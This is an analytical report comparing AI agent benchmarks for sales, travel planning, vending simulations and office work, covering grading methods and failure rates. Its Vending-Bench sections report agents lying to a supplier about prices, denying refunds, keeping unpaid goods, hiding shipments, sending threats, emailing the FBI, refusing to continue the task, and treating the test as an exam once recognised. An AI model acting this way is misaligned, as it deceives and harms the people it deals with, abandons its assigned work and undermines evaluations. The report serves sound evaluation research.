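A rejection can also help an agent correct a mistake before it does any harm. When a customer asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to transfer $1,000 from an account holding $180, the agent checked the transfer with a tool before moving any money, and the tool reported insufficient funds. The agent told the customer, who said they had meant $50. It then checked the smaller transfer and made it.

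### What replies hide

Banerjee and colleagues also calculated how the four systems they examined would have scored if only their replies counted. Grading only the replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, would have passed 524 tasks instead of 464.

Part of this gap arises because reply-only grading counts the 153 tasks without a check on the reply as passes, whatever the agent did. Some of the 60 tasks that separate the two scores may therefore involve no misleading reply. Still, checking the required actions removed 45 to 50 apparent successes per model, more than the other checks did. Missing or wrong actions were also the most common cause of failure for every model.

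If a benchmark requires particular actions, an agent can fail even when it reaches the right result with a different tool and the customer would see no difference. A check of only the final state, like τ-bench's, avoids this problem but doesn't detect skipped steps.

### Tasks with explicit prohibitions

In 165 of the tasks, the checks include an action the agent must not take. For example, the agent may have to report an account balance without taking a payment, or change one customer's record without changing another's. An agent fails if it attempts a forbidden action, even if the software blocks it.

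Across all sixteen models, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs on tasks with prohibitions but completed only 66.8% of them, compared with 82.1% on the 390 tasks without prohibitions. In 644 of the 876 failed runs on tasks with prohibitions, the agent broke no prohibition but did not do the permitted work correctly. The rest, about a quarter, involved a forbidden action or change.

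A high compliance rate can therefore mean an agent did very little. Nemotron Super 3 complied with the prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of these tasks, but completed only 59.4% of the tasks.

The 15-point gap between the two groups could reflect the kind of task rather than the prohibitions. About a third of the tasks with forbidden actions are in customer support, where agents did badly in general. To measure the effect of a prohibition, someone would have to run the same task with and without it.

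### Revenue Bench

The other autumn benchmark, Rox's Revenue Bench, covers a different kind of sales work. Rox, a San Francisco company, tested 49 models on its 36 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). In each task, an agent receives an informal request along with messages, company policies and a CRM system whose contents change while the agent works. Sales experts checked that the invented situations were realistic. A material mistake, such as quoting the wrong price or revealing confidential information, reduces the task's score to zero.

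Most leading models had average scores of about 85% to 91%, but they fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Ten of the 49 models did not fully complete any task. Agents did well at preparing for meetings and forecasting sales, but had trouble judging which deals were most likely to close and getting the right approvals. Rox described full completion as "close to zero" in revenue operations (the work of running the sales process) and sales development (finding and contacting possible customers).

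Thirty percent of 36 tasks is about 11. If each model attempted each task once, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 47%. The difference between 30% and the scores on *CRM-Agent-Bench* is too large to be explained by chance, but small differences between the leading models probably mean little.

The two benchmarks' results differ even for the same job. Models completed an average of 85.8% of the sales tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, which come from an application for sales development representatives. Both scores require an agent to get everything right, so grading alone cannot explain the difference. The tasks may explain more of it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the harness gives the agent a short set of instructions and a few relevant tools. In Revenue Bench, the agent has to work out what an informal request calls for and which messages and policies matter. A result for "sales"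 can therefore depend heavily on which part of a salesperson's work the benchmark covers.

Rox sells the kind of agent it is testing, so it gains if buyers conclude that a general-purpose model is not enough. In the press release for the benchmark, *Leading AI agents fully complete fewer than a third of sales tasks* (2026), Rox describes itself as a builder of revenue agents for very large businesses. According to Sridharan's *Revenue's Turn*, its product handles everything from finding customers to renewing contracts without human involvement. Three weeks before it released the results, Rox raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion (Quasim, *Rox raises $100 million at $1.3 billion valuation to challenge Salesforce*, 2026).

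Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, is also an interested party. Rox lists Snorkel AI as a customer for its sales software and uses Snorkel AI's tools to evaluate models.

Rox's explanation for why sales should be hard is that the facts about a sale change daily, whereas a codebase stays still while an agent works on it (Goel, *Why Revenue Agents are Uniquely Hard to Build*). A customer's main contact may be promoted, or a deal that seemed lost may resume. Revenue Bench includes such changes, but showing that they cause the failures would require repeating the same tasks with records that stay fixed.

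### Partial credit and all-or-nothing grading

An agent can meet an average of 88% of each task's requirements and still complete only 30% of its tasks. Under the r^H formula, with requirements in place of steps, this happens when each task has nine or ten requirements. The same runs can therefore look nearly complete with partial credit and mostly unsuccessful with all-or-nothing grading.

The average score and the share of perfect runs don't show how bad an agent's failures are, even when reported together. Suppose an agent averages 88% and gets a perfect score on 30% of its runs. If it never makes a material mistake, its other runs average 83%, so it typically leaves out about a sixth of the work on those runs. Another agent with the same two numbers could score zero on 10% of its runs, because of material mistakes such as quoting a wrong price, and average about 97% on the remaining 60%.

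*ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents on conversations with three subtasks each. Agents completed 69.6% of the subtasks but all three in only 39.8% of the conversations. The models ranked almost identically on both measures, with a correlation of 0.97, whereas on HealthAdminBench the choice of grading changed which agent came first. *ToolTurns* also scored the quality of the conversation, but this score had a correlation of only 0.23 with task success, so a model that converses well may be no better at completing the tasks.

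Partial credit suits work that a person will check and finish. A salesperson who receives a meeting brief with one section missing can add it and still save time. *Sales Research Agent & Sales Research Bench* (Bhol, 2025) presents Microsoft's benchmark for sales analysis, which is work of this kind, since a manager can ignore a poor chart and use the rest. The benchmark scores written answers and charts on eight qualities, such as relevance and whether the claims rest on the data. Partial credit also helps developers, because it registers progress on tasks that no agent can yet complete. It is less useful when errors are hard to see. If a forecast contains an unmarked error, the reader has to check every figure.

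All-or-nothing grading is better for actions that take effect without review, such as refunds and transfers. Sending the receipt and logging the payment correctly doesn't help a customer whom the agent has charged twice. But this method treats every requirement as equally important, so an agent that leaves a detail out of its reply fails just like one that empties the wrong account. Revenue Bench partly addresses this with its rule about material mistakes, which gives no credit to an agent that does serious harm but lets one that makes a minor omission keep most of its score.

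All-or-nothing scores also depend on how many requirements the testers list for each task. An agent that meets each requirement 97% of the time would complete 86% of tasks with five requirements but 54% of tasks with 20. A benchmark with longer lists will make its domain look harder than another, even if the agent is equally good at both.

Grading errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct items, a perfect agent scores 98% with partial credit but appears to complete only 82% of ten-item tasks. Real graders can be much less accurate. Snorkel AI reports that the first model Rox built to judge its sales emails agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time. Using an improved version, the two companies found that a prototype agent used the wrong recipient's name in about 11% of its emails.

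## Planning and running a simulated business

All-or-nothing grading suits plans well, because their parts depend on one another. A travel plan with one night missing leaves somebody without a bed.

"Planning" can mean producing a plan that meets every requirement at once, such as an itinerary within a budget, or keeping a plan going as circumstances change, as a shopkeeper does when a delivery comes late. An agent could be good at one skill and bad at the other, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for each.

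### Meeting every requirement at once

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to plan trips of three, five or seven days between American cities. A three-day trip covers one city and a seven-day trip covers three. The agents could search almost four million records using six tools, for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. They could save what they found in a notebook, and had at most 30 steps.

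A plan has to meet the traveller's own requirements, called hard constraints, and commonsense constraints, which apply to every trip although the traveller never mentions them.

| Kind | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| Commonsense | Use only flights, hotels and other items that exist in the records |
| | Leave out no essential information, such as where to sleep |
| | Keep each day's activities in that day's city |
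| | Follow a sensible route |
| | Repeat no restaurant |
| | Repeat no attraction |
| | Avoid conflicting transport, such as flying and also driving one's own car |
| | Respect each place's minimum number of nights |
| Hard | Stay within the budget |
| | Follow any wishes about house rules, room type, cuisine or transport |

A plan fails if it violates even one of these constraints. This is reasonable for most of them, because a traveller can't use a plan that relies on an invented flight or exceeds the budget. The rule is harsher on a plan that visits the same restaurant twice, which many travellers would accept.

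Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for each of the 1,225 requests, so every request has at least one solution. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

In February 2024, GPT-4-Turbo produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four models produced none. GPT-4-Turbo failed partly because it gathered too little information. For seven-day trips, it saved an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notebook, compared with four in the students' plans, and it often filled the gaps with invented details. It was also bad at planning. When Xie and colleagues gave it all the necessary information and asked only for the plan, it succeeded just 4.4% of the time.

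When given the information, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints. If it had met each of the eight independently at that rate, 18% of its plans would have met all eight, close to the actual 15.2%. The r^H formula works better here than it did for HealthAdminBench, where failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

The budget and minimum-stay constraints caused most of the failures. On the easiest requests, GPT-4-Turbo stayed within the budget 37.4% of the time and respected the minimum stays equally often. If the two were independent, only 14% of plans would have met both, and 8.0% met every constraint. An agent can check whether a restaurant exists without considering the rest of the plan, but the budget depends on every booking in the trip. Xie and colleagues suggest that agents need to look ahead or go back and revise earlier choices, which a model does not naturally do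 when it writes a plan from beginning to end.

These scores are nearly three years old, and GPT-4-Turbo is several generations behind current models. The scores show how early planning agents performed, but they are poor evidence of how often agents fail now.

### One wrong date, three wrong bookings

Some agents in the TravelPlanner tests searched for flights on the wrong date. All the records are from 2022, so the search returned nothing, and the agents repeated it with the same date until the harness stopped them. A wrong date, like a wrong customer ID, can do more harm when the search returns real results.

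Suppose a traveller with $900 wants to fly from Seattle to Dallas on 3 May, spend two nights there and two in Houston, and fly home on 7 May. The agent chooses the right flights, for $350 in total, but writes in its notebook that the traveller arrives on 4 May. It then chooses three more bookings.

| Booking | Agent's dates | Correct dates | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment in Dallas | Nights of 4 and 5 May | Nights of 3 and 4 May | $220 |
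| Bus to Houston | 6 May | 5 May | $40 |
| Hotel in Houston | Nights of 6 and 7 May | Nights of 5 and 6 May | $240 |

The three bookings fit together and the $850 total is within the budget, but the traveller has nowhere to sleep on 3 May and has paid for a night in Houston after flying home. The error is in the notebook entry, and the agent handled everything after it correctly.

Correcting the notebook may not be enough to repair the plan. Suppose the Dallas apartment is full on 3 May and the cheapest alternative costs $280 for two nights. The total rises to $910, over the $900 budget. The agent now has to find a cheaper hotel in Houston, even though the original mistake was about Dallas. With a Houston hotel at $210, the trip costs $880. An agent that repairs one booking at a time could easily stop after fixing Dallas and leave the trip over budget.

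### Leaving the constraints to a solver

Ordinary software is good at this kind of search. A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of choices and a list of rules, then finds a combination that obeys every rule or proves that none exists. For the Texas trip, the choices are the apartment, the bus and the hotel. The rules are that the first night must match the arrival date, each stay must meet the minimum, and the total must not exceed $900. The solver searches the options for Dallas and Houston together, so it finds the $880 combination without having to revise an earlier decision.

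In an agent built this way, the language model reads the request, gathers the options and translates the requirements into rules, and the solver chooses among the options. Xie and colleagues tested a much simpler program, a greedy search that aims for the lowest cost at each choice. It met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of its plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with the information supplied. But it never met all the commonsense constraints, so it produced no valid plans. A full solver can handle both kinds of constraint, but only if someone writes them all down as rules.

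A solver cannot detect false information. If the model wrongly enters 4 May as the traveller's arrival date, the solver returns the same neat but useless plan as the agent in the example. It also cannot account for any requirement that the model fails to translate. When GPT-4-Turbo had to gather its own information, only about a third of its plans kept entirely to real records. For the rest, a solver's options would have included some hotels and flights that did not exist. Solvers should therefore help most with budgets and minimum stays, and least with mistakes made while reading the request or collecting the data.

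Real requests may also have no solution, or leave out something the agent needs to know. TravelBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), covers both cases, using real travel queries and ten tools with stored results. Some tasks require the agent to draw out the user's preferences over several turns, while others require it to recognise that it can't do what was asked. A solver can prove that no hotel fits a budget, but it can't work out that the traveller would be happy with a shorter stay.

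### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested the second kind of planning. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. A second agent does physical jobs such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Sales depend on price, variety, weather and the day of the week.

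None of these jobs is difficult, and the agent has few constraints to balance at any one moment, but it is hard to keep going for a long time. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and processes about 25 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), but the agent sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens. It can save older information in notes or a database. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues treat the length of a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and the system's memory as three separate properties. In Vending-Bench, the task is very long and the agent can read only a small part of its history at once, so its notes matter a great deal.

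Each model had five runs in the original tests of February 2025. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

| Who ran the business | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result was more than twice the person's, but the model made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. An owner who could run the business only once might reasonably have preferred the person. However, there was only one human run, so it is unknown how much people's results would vary.

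Even in its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often made the mistake of ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those already in storage. The agent kept detailed sales figures and noticed that weekends were busier, but it also wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never read them again.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

The failed runs usually began when the agent misread an expected delivery date. After an order, the supplier emails this date to the agent. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to put them in the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the second agent reported that the items were missing. The first agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery notice.

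Instead, many agents treated the error message as a sign of a larger breakdown. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually giving one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same initial mistake and later began writing the names of tools instead of calling them. It did this for about 1,300 messages, and the business made no progress during that time.

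Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run got worse because of a second false belief, that the run would end after ten days without sales. The actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. The agent announced that it had closed the business, called the continuing $2 fee a crime and emailed the FBI. It then refused to carry on, although it still had most of its money.

Recovery was possible but slow. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived, and it started selling again.

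Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause these breakdowns. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the agent's 30,000-token window filled up and the day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. This is good evidence that growing text was not the only cause, but weaker evidence against forgetting. An agent starts to lose old messages only once its window is full, so a failure some weeks later could still come from a forgotten order. However, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens and better when it could see only 10,000, which is evidence against forgetting.

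### A harder market and better results

*Vending-Bench 2* is the successor from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded. The agent now runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised or go out of business. Deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, so the higher scores do not come from better models alone.

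The table gives average balances and the month of each report. Every agent started with $500.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $8,000 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
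| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |

The February figures come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and most of the September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The November figures come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth.

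Results appear to vary less between runs than they used to. Andon Labs reports an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 (7%) over five runs for GPT-6 Astra, and $11,182 ± $2,094 (19%) for Opus 5. If these margins are standard errors, the variation between single runs is about twice as large. Either way, it is far smaller than in the first benchmark, where the leading model quadrupled its money on average but lost money in some runs. Repeating the test is expensive, at $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, so there are only five or six runs to judge each model by.

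A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If an agent handled 99.9% of messages correctly and any error ended the run, it would get through 3,000 messages only 5% of the time. The leading agents keep trading because most errors do not put a shop out of business. An agent that overpays for crisps one week earns less, but it can order at a lower price the next. This is one reason an agent may look steady over thousands of messages in Vending-Bench 2 and still fail most of the cases in χ-Bench, which are much shorter but have errors that are harder to recover from.

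### What a bank balance rewards

The final balance measures how much money the agent made, regardless of how. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The rival matched the false price. Andon Labs also found that Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a matter of policy. All of these raise the balance. In τ-bench or *CRM-Agent-Bench*, wrongly withholding a refund would make the agent fail the task.

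Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. This was partly right, because Andon Labs had built such events into the benchmark. It then placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices. The same suspicions would also harm a real shop, though its manager would have less reason to hold them.

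A balance shows how much an agent earned but little about why. *AutoVend* (2026) therefore scores separate parts of a vending operation at individual sites and examines how results change over time and with the size of the business. Other new simulations of long-running shops include RetailBench, which covers a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, which covers up to four online stores that share a warehouse and so is closer to logistics work.

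In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents use their own ideas to start real businesses instead of simulated ones. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New shops often lose money at first, whoever runs them, and finding something people want to buy is a different problem from keeping a vending machine stocked.

### Bad plans or lost facts?

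Agents failed for different reasons in different benchmarks. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo failed even when it had all the facts, so the problem was planning itself. A year later, the agents in the first Vending-Bench had a sound plan to order, stock and sell goods, but failed mostly because they lost track of where the goods were.

The evidence from vending suggests that the best current models are held back more by poor decisions than by losing track of facts. Andon Labs reports that the top agents use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and are good at finding low prices. The benchmark's makers estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. An agent that never loses track of its stock can still fall far short of that if it buys from the wrong suppliers or stocks the wrong goods. GPT-5.1, an older model,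 trusted its suppliers too readily. In one case quoted by Futurism, it paid a supplier before agreeing what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

Agents still forget facts. Andon Labs says that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true one in view or made up the number on purpose. 新智元 lists poor memory among Fable 5.2's weaknesses, along with weak bargaining that made it pay 40% more for the same goods. These two weaknesses can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that has forgotten it once bought cans for 80 cents may accept $1.10 as a fair price, which looks like bad bargaining.

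Studies that sort failures into categories have the same difficulty. Planning errors were the largest category in HORIZON, but one of its examples, deleting a backup before the copy is finished, could also happen because the agent lost track of the copy. Wang and colleagues traced 71 of 95 failed runs to a fault in the agent's "task and knowledge state", which covers both plans and facts.

TravelPlanner's method would give a clearer answer. Xie and colleagues tested planning separately from information gathering by giving the agent the information it needed. A vending benchmark could similarly provide a correct list of the agent's stock, orders, cash and past prices every morning. Any rise in the final balance would show how much money the agent had been losing through poor record-keeping, and most of the remaining gap to $63,000 would come from its decisions.

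## Do failure rates differ by domain? Benchmarks that compare several

The best agents complete more than 80% of the customer service tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* and 28% of the healthcare administration tasks in the original χ-Bench results. Agents may be worse at healthcare administration, but the two tests also differ in their models, harnesses, grading and task length. Studies that run the same agents on several kinds of work better isolate the effect of the domain.

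### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the domain, running the same models in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% in one harness and 36.3% in another on the same hospital tasks, a gap that readers could mistake for a difference between domains. Even a shared harness may treat domains differently. The one in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, split customer support into eleven branches and onboarding into two.

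Grading must also be equally strict in every domain, and each task needs several attempts to distinguish tasks that an agent never completes from those it completes half the time. Each domain also needs enough tasks. With about 100 tasks, a model's score typically has a standard error of about four percentage points, so two domains must differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

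Differences in task length can look like differences between domains, because an agent that is equally reliable at every step still completes fewer of the longer tasks. Testers can match tasks by the number of actions or by how long people take to complete them, but tasks that match on one measure sometimes differ on the other.

Matching the difficulty of tasks across domains is the hardest condition to meet. Testers can't judge difficulty by how often agents fail, because matching tasks that way would remove the difference they want to measure. They need a measure based on people, such as the share of trained staff who complete each task correctly, but benchmarks rarely include one.

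### Five kinds of business work

Thinkingbox-Bench meets most of these conditions. *ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which are set at five invented companies. Agents serve customers of an online shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. They also handle employees' IT requests at a digital bank, and IT and HR requests at a consulting firm. Most of the researchers were Microsoft employees or interns.

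All the models use the same harness and simulated user, and each attempts every task 20 times. The grader compares the final records with the only correct result. In 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's last message.

The table gives average success for all 14 models in the main comparison and for the five with the highest overall scores. The last column shows how the top five would do if tasks differed only in length. It applies the r^H formula to the success rate per action implied by their retail score (93.3%).

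| Domain | Actions per task | Words of policy | All 14 models | Top five | Top five, predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | 945 | 58.8% | 73.8% | (baseline) |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 2,471 | 33.2% | 58.9% | 72% |
| Consulting firm's IT and HR | 5.8 | 1,747 | 36.2% | 57.9% | 67% |
| Bank's IT support | 6.7 | 3,392 | 37.4% | 62.5% | 63% |
| Hotel bookings | 8.8 | 3,684 | 39.6% | 58.6% | 54% |

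Retail and insurance tasks need about the same number of actions, so task length cannot explain the 26-point gap between them. Weaker models account for much of the gap. Grok 4.3 completed 43.9% of its retail attempts and 2.6% of its insurance attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of its retail attempts and 8.3% of its insurance attempts, although a chart in the same paper shows 14.7% for insurance. Among the top five models, the gap shrinks to 15 points.

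For these five models, the other four domains are less than five points apart, and insurance is no longer the hardest. Retail was the easiest domain for all five, but the hardest domain differed between models. Claude Opus 5 did worst on hotel bookings (50.0%), GPT-6 Astra on insurance (46.6%), and the other three on the consulting firm's requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied little across domains, from 57.5% to 67.7%.

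Length is enough to explain the top models' results at the bank and the hotel chain, but they scored 13 points lower than length predicts on insurance and nine points lower on the consulting firm's requests. A long policy is not enough to explain the low insurance scores. The insurer's policy is more than twice as long as the shop's, but the bank's is even longer, and the models did about as well there as length predicts.

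Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures, but they did not test this. Mistakes by the simulated user are an unlikely cause, because they were flagged more often in retail. Language models auditing a sample of conversations flagged unsupported or contradictory statements in 8.2% of the simulated user's replies in retail and 5.8% in insurance, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

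The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues balanced the number of tasks in each domain but did not match the tasks by how hard people find them. They adapted the tasks from confidential business cases and do not present them as a representative sample, so a different set of insurance tasks could produce a smaller or larger gap.

### Steady and erratic models

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, and it completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^20 would have been 0.665^20, or 0.03%, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

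Other models with similar average success spread their failures much more widely.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks completed every time | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra resemble the steady agent in the earlier example of ten refund tasks, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 resemble the erratic one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on pass@1, but GPT-5.4 is much more fragile when the same tasks are repeated. Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks.

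The 106 tasks that Opus 5 never completed account for about 62% of its failed attempts. Most of these tasks are possible, because Kimi K3 completed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, including at least 75 of the 106. A company using Opus 5 could find the kinds of request it always gets wrong and send them to a person. This would help much less with Kimi K3, because it has mixed results on four-fifths of the tasks.

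### How the failures differed

Li and colleagues sorted each failed run into one of four types. On average across the models, 80% of failures were tool problems from which the agent did not recover, such as an error message, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing.

In one such run, a newly promoted bank employee asked for permission to edit records in a program where he could only read them. Under the bank's policy, a change of access level counts as a new request. The agent called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had access to the program. The agent did not recover from the error.

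| Domain | Unrecovered tool problem | Wrong change to the records | Unfinished conversation | No change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.8% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Hotel bookings | 84.0% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| Car insurance | 51.3% | 29.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Bank's IT support | 81.7% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Consulting firm's IT and HR | 75.2% | 10.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |

The sorting exaggerates the importance of tool problems. A run that fits several types goes into the first that applies, and tool problems come first. For example, a run in which the agent fails to find a customer and later refunds the wrong order counts under tool problems.

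Insurance stands out because in 30% of its failures, the agent made a wrong change but had no tool problem that it failed to recover from. In some insurance tasks, the agent must work out a new due date for a payment. If it enters a valid but wrong date, the software may accept it without an error message to prompt a correction. This could make insurance errors harder to repair. However, weaker models make more of these wrong changes in general, and they failed especially often in insurance, so the high share may partly reflect which models were failing.

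Most failures would be hard for a manager to spot. In 67% of the 79,853 failed runs covered by a separate analysis, the agent had changed the records, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. The final-state check found a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs and an extra record or change in 43%.

### Long software tasks and long document tasks

*Beyond pass@1* provides evidence against the idea that office work is especially fragile. It compares software engineering, web research and document processing on 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of domain and length. The researchers tested ten open models in the same two harnesses and ran each task three times per harness. They divided each task into three to six weighted parts and gave partial credit. The table shows average scores, out of 1, in the simpler harness.

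| Time a person needs | Software engineering | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software had the highest score on the shortest tasks and the lowest on the longest. Document processing started lower but hardly declined as tasks got longer. A benchmark with only five-minute tasks would therefore make agents look best at software, even though they scored highest on document processing when tasks were long.

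Tasks in the two domains take people the same amount of time, but they take agents different numbers of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a model can read a long file in a single call. A software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. If an agent gets 98% of its calls right in both domains, it completes 89% of tasks with six calls and 67% of tasks with 20. Agents could therefore appear more reliable on document work largely because it takes fewer calls.

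The limits on each run may also have hurt results in software more. The harness stopped a run once the model had read 120,000 tokens in total, and an agent rereads its growing history with each call, so runs with more calls use up that limit faster. Grading also differed by domain, as the researchers ran software through test suites, compared documents with correct files or formats, and allowed some leeway in web research because websites change.

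Stronger models had a smaller gap between domains, as in Thinkingbox-Bench. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the four best models fully completed an average of 78% in software and 90% in document processing, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other six averaged 20% and 43%, a gap of 23 points. The best models still failed software tasks about twice as often as document-processing tasks.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B completed 68% of the longer web research tasks but only 12% of the longer software tasks. GLM-4.5 Air did better at software, completing 77% of those tasks and 50% of the web research tasks. Mistral 24B did slightly better at software than at documents.

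These document tasks resemble only part of the work in an insurance office or a sales team. The agent converts spreadsheets, merges data files, looks for contradictions between policies or combines technical specifications. It works on local copies, so it can usually overwrite a mistake. It doesn't have to get information from a customer or submit a form it can't take back. The results show that agents can handle some long office tasks well, but they are weak evidence about tasks that involve questioning customers or taking irreversible actions.

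### Software and office jobs in one company

An older benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), tested agents on both software and office work in the same simulated software company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, completed 21 of 69 software tasks (30%), but none of the 15 administrative tasks and one of the 12 finance tasks. This contrast helped give office agents their reputation for weakness, since many people would find the administrative tasks easier than the programming.

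Other office jobs do not fit the pattern. The same agent completed 10 of 28 project management tasks (36%), a higher share than in software, and 7 of 29 human resources tasks (24%). Across all four office jobs, it completed 18 of 84 tasks (21%). The nine-point gap between software and office work could easily be due to chance with samples this small. The result is also two years old, and newer models have long surpassed the one tested.

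### Comparing domains by human working time

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, covers a wider range of work. Thomas Kwa and colleagues converted published scores from nine benchmarks into 50% time horizons. This puts different domains on one scale without assuming that their tasks are equally long.

The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. In computer use, where agents click through websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

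In METR's software tests, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. At that rate, on a task that takes a person half an hour, an agent with a 100-minute horizon would succeed 74% of the time, and one with a two-minute horizon about 9% of the time.

The horizon in computer use was growing about as fast as in software. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a lag of just under two years, which matches METR's estimate. A low success rate may therefore mean that agents are at an earlier stage in a domain, rather than that they will stay weak there.

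Tools may have caused part of the gap. OSWorld, a test of desktop work, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which an agent can make even when it understands the task. METR notes that misclicks might not explain the low scores on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

The comparison controls for task length better than most, but not for other conditions. The scores come from different leaderboards with different harnesses, and the human completion times for some benchmarks are only estimates. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. None of the benchmarks covers healthcare administration, sales or scheduling. METR notes that they mostly leave out the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

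The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of difficulty for some work. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. The same may be true of long documents, which would fit the flat scores in *Beyond pass@1*.

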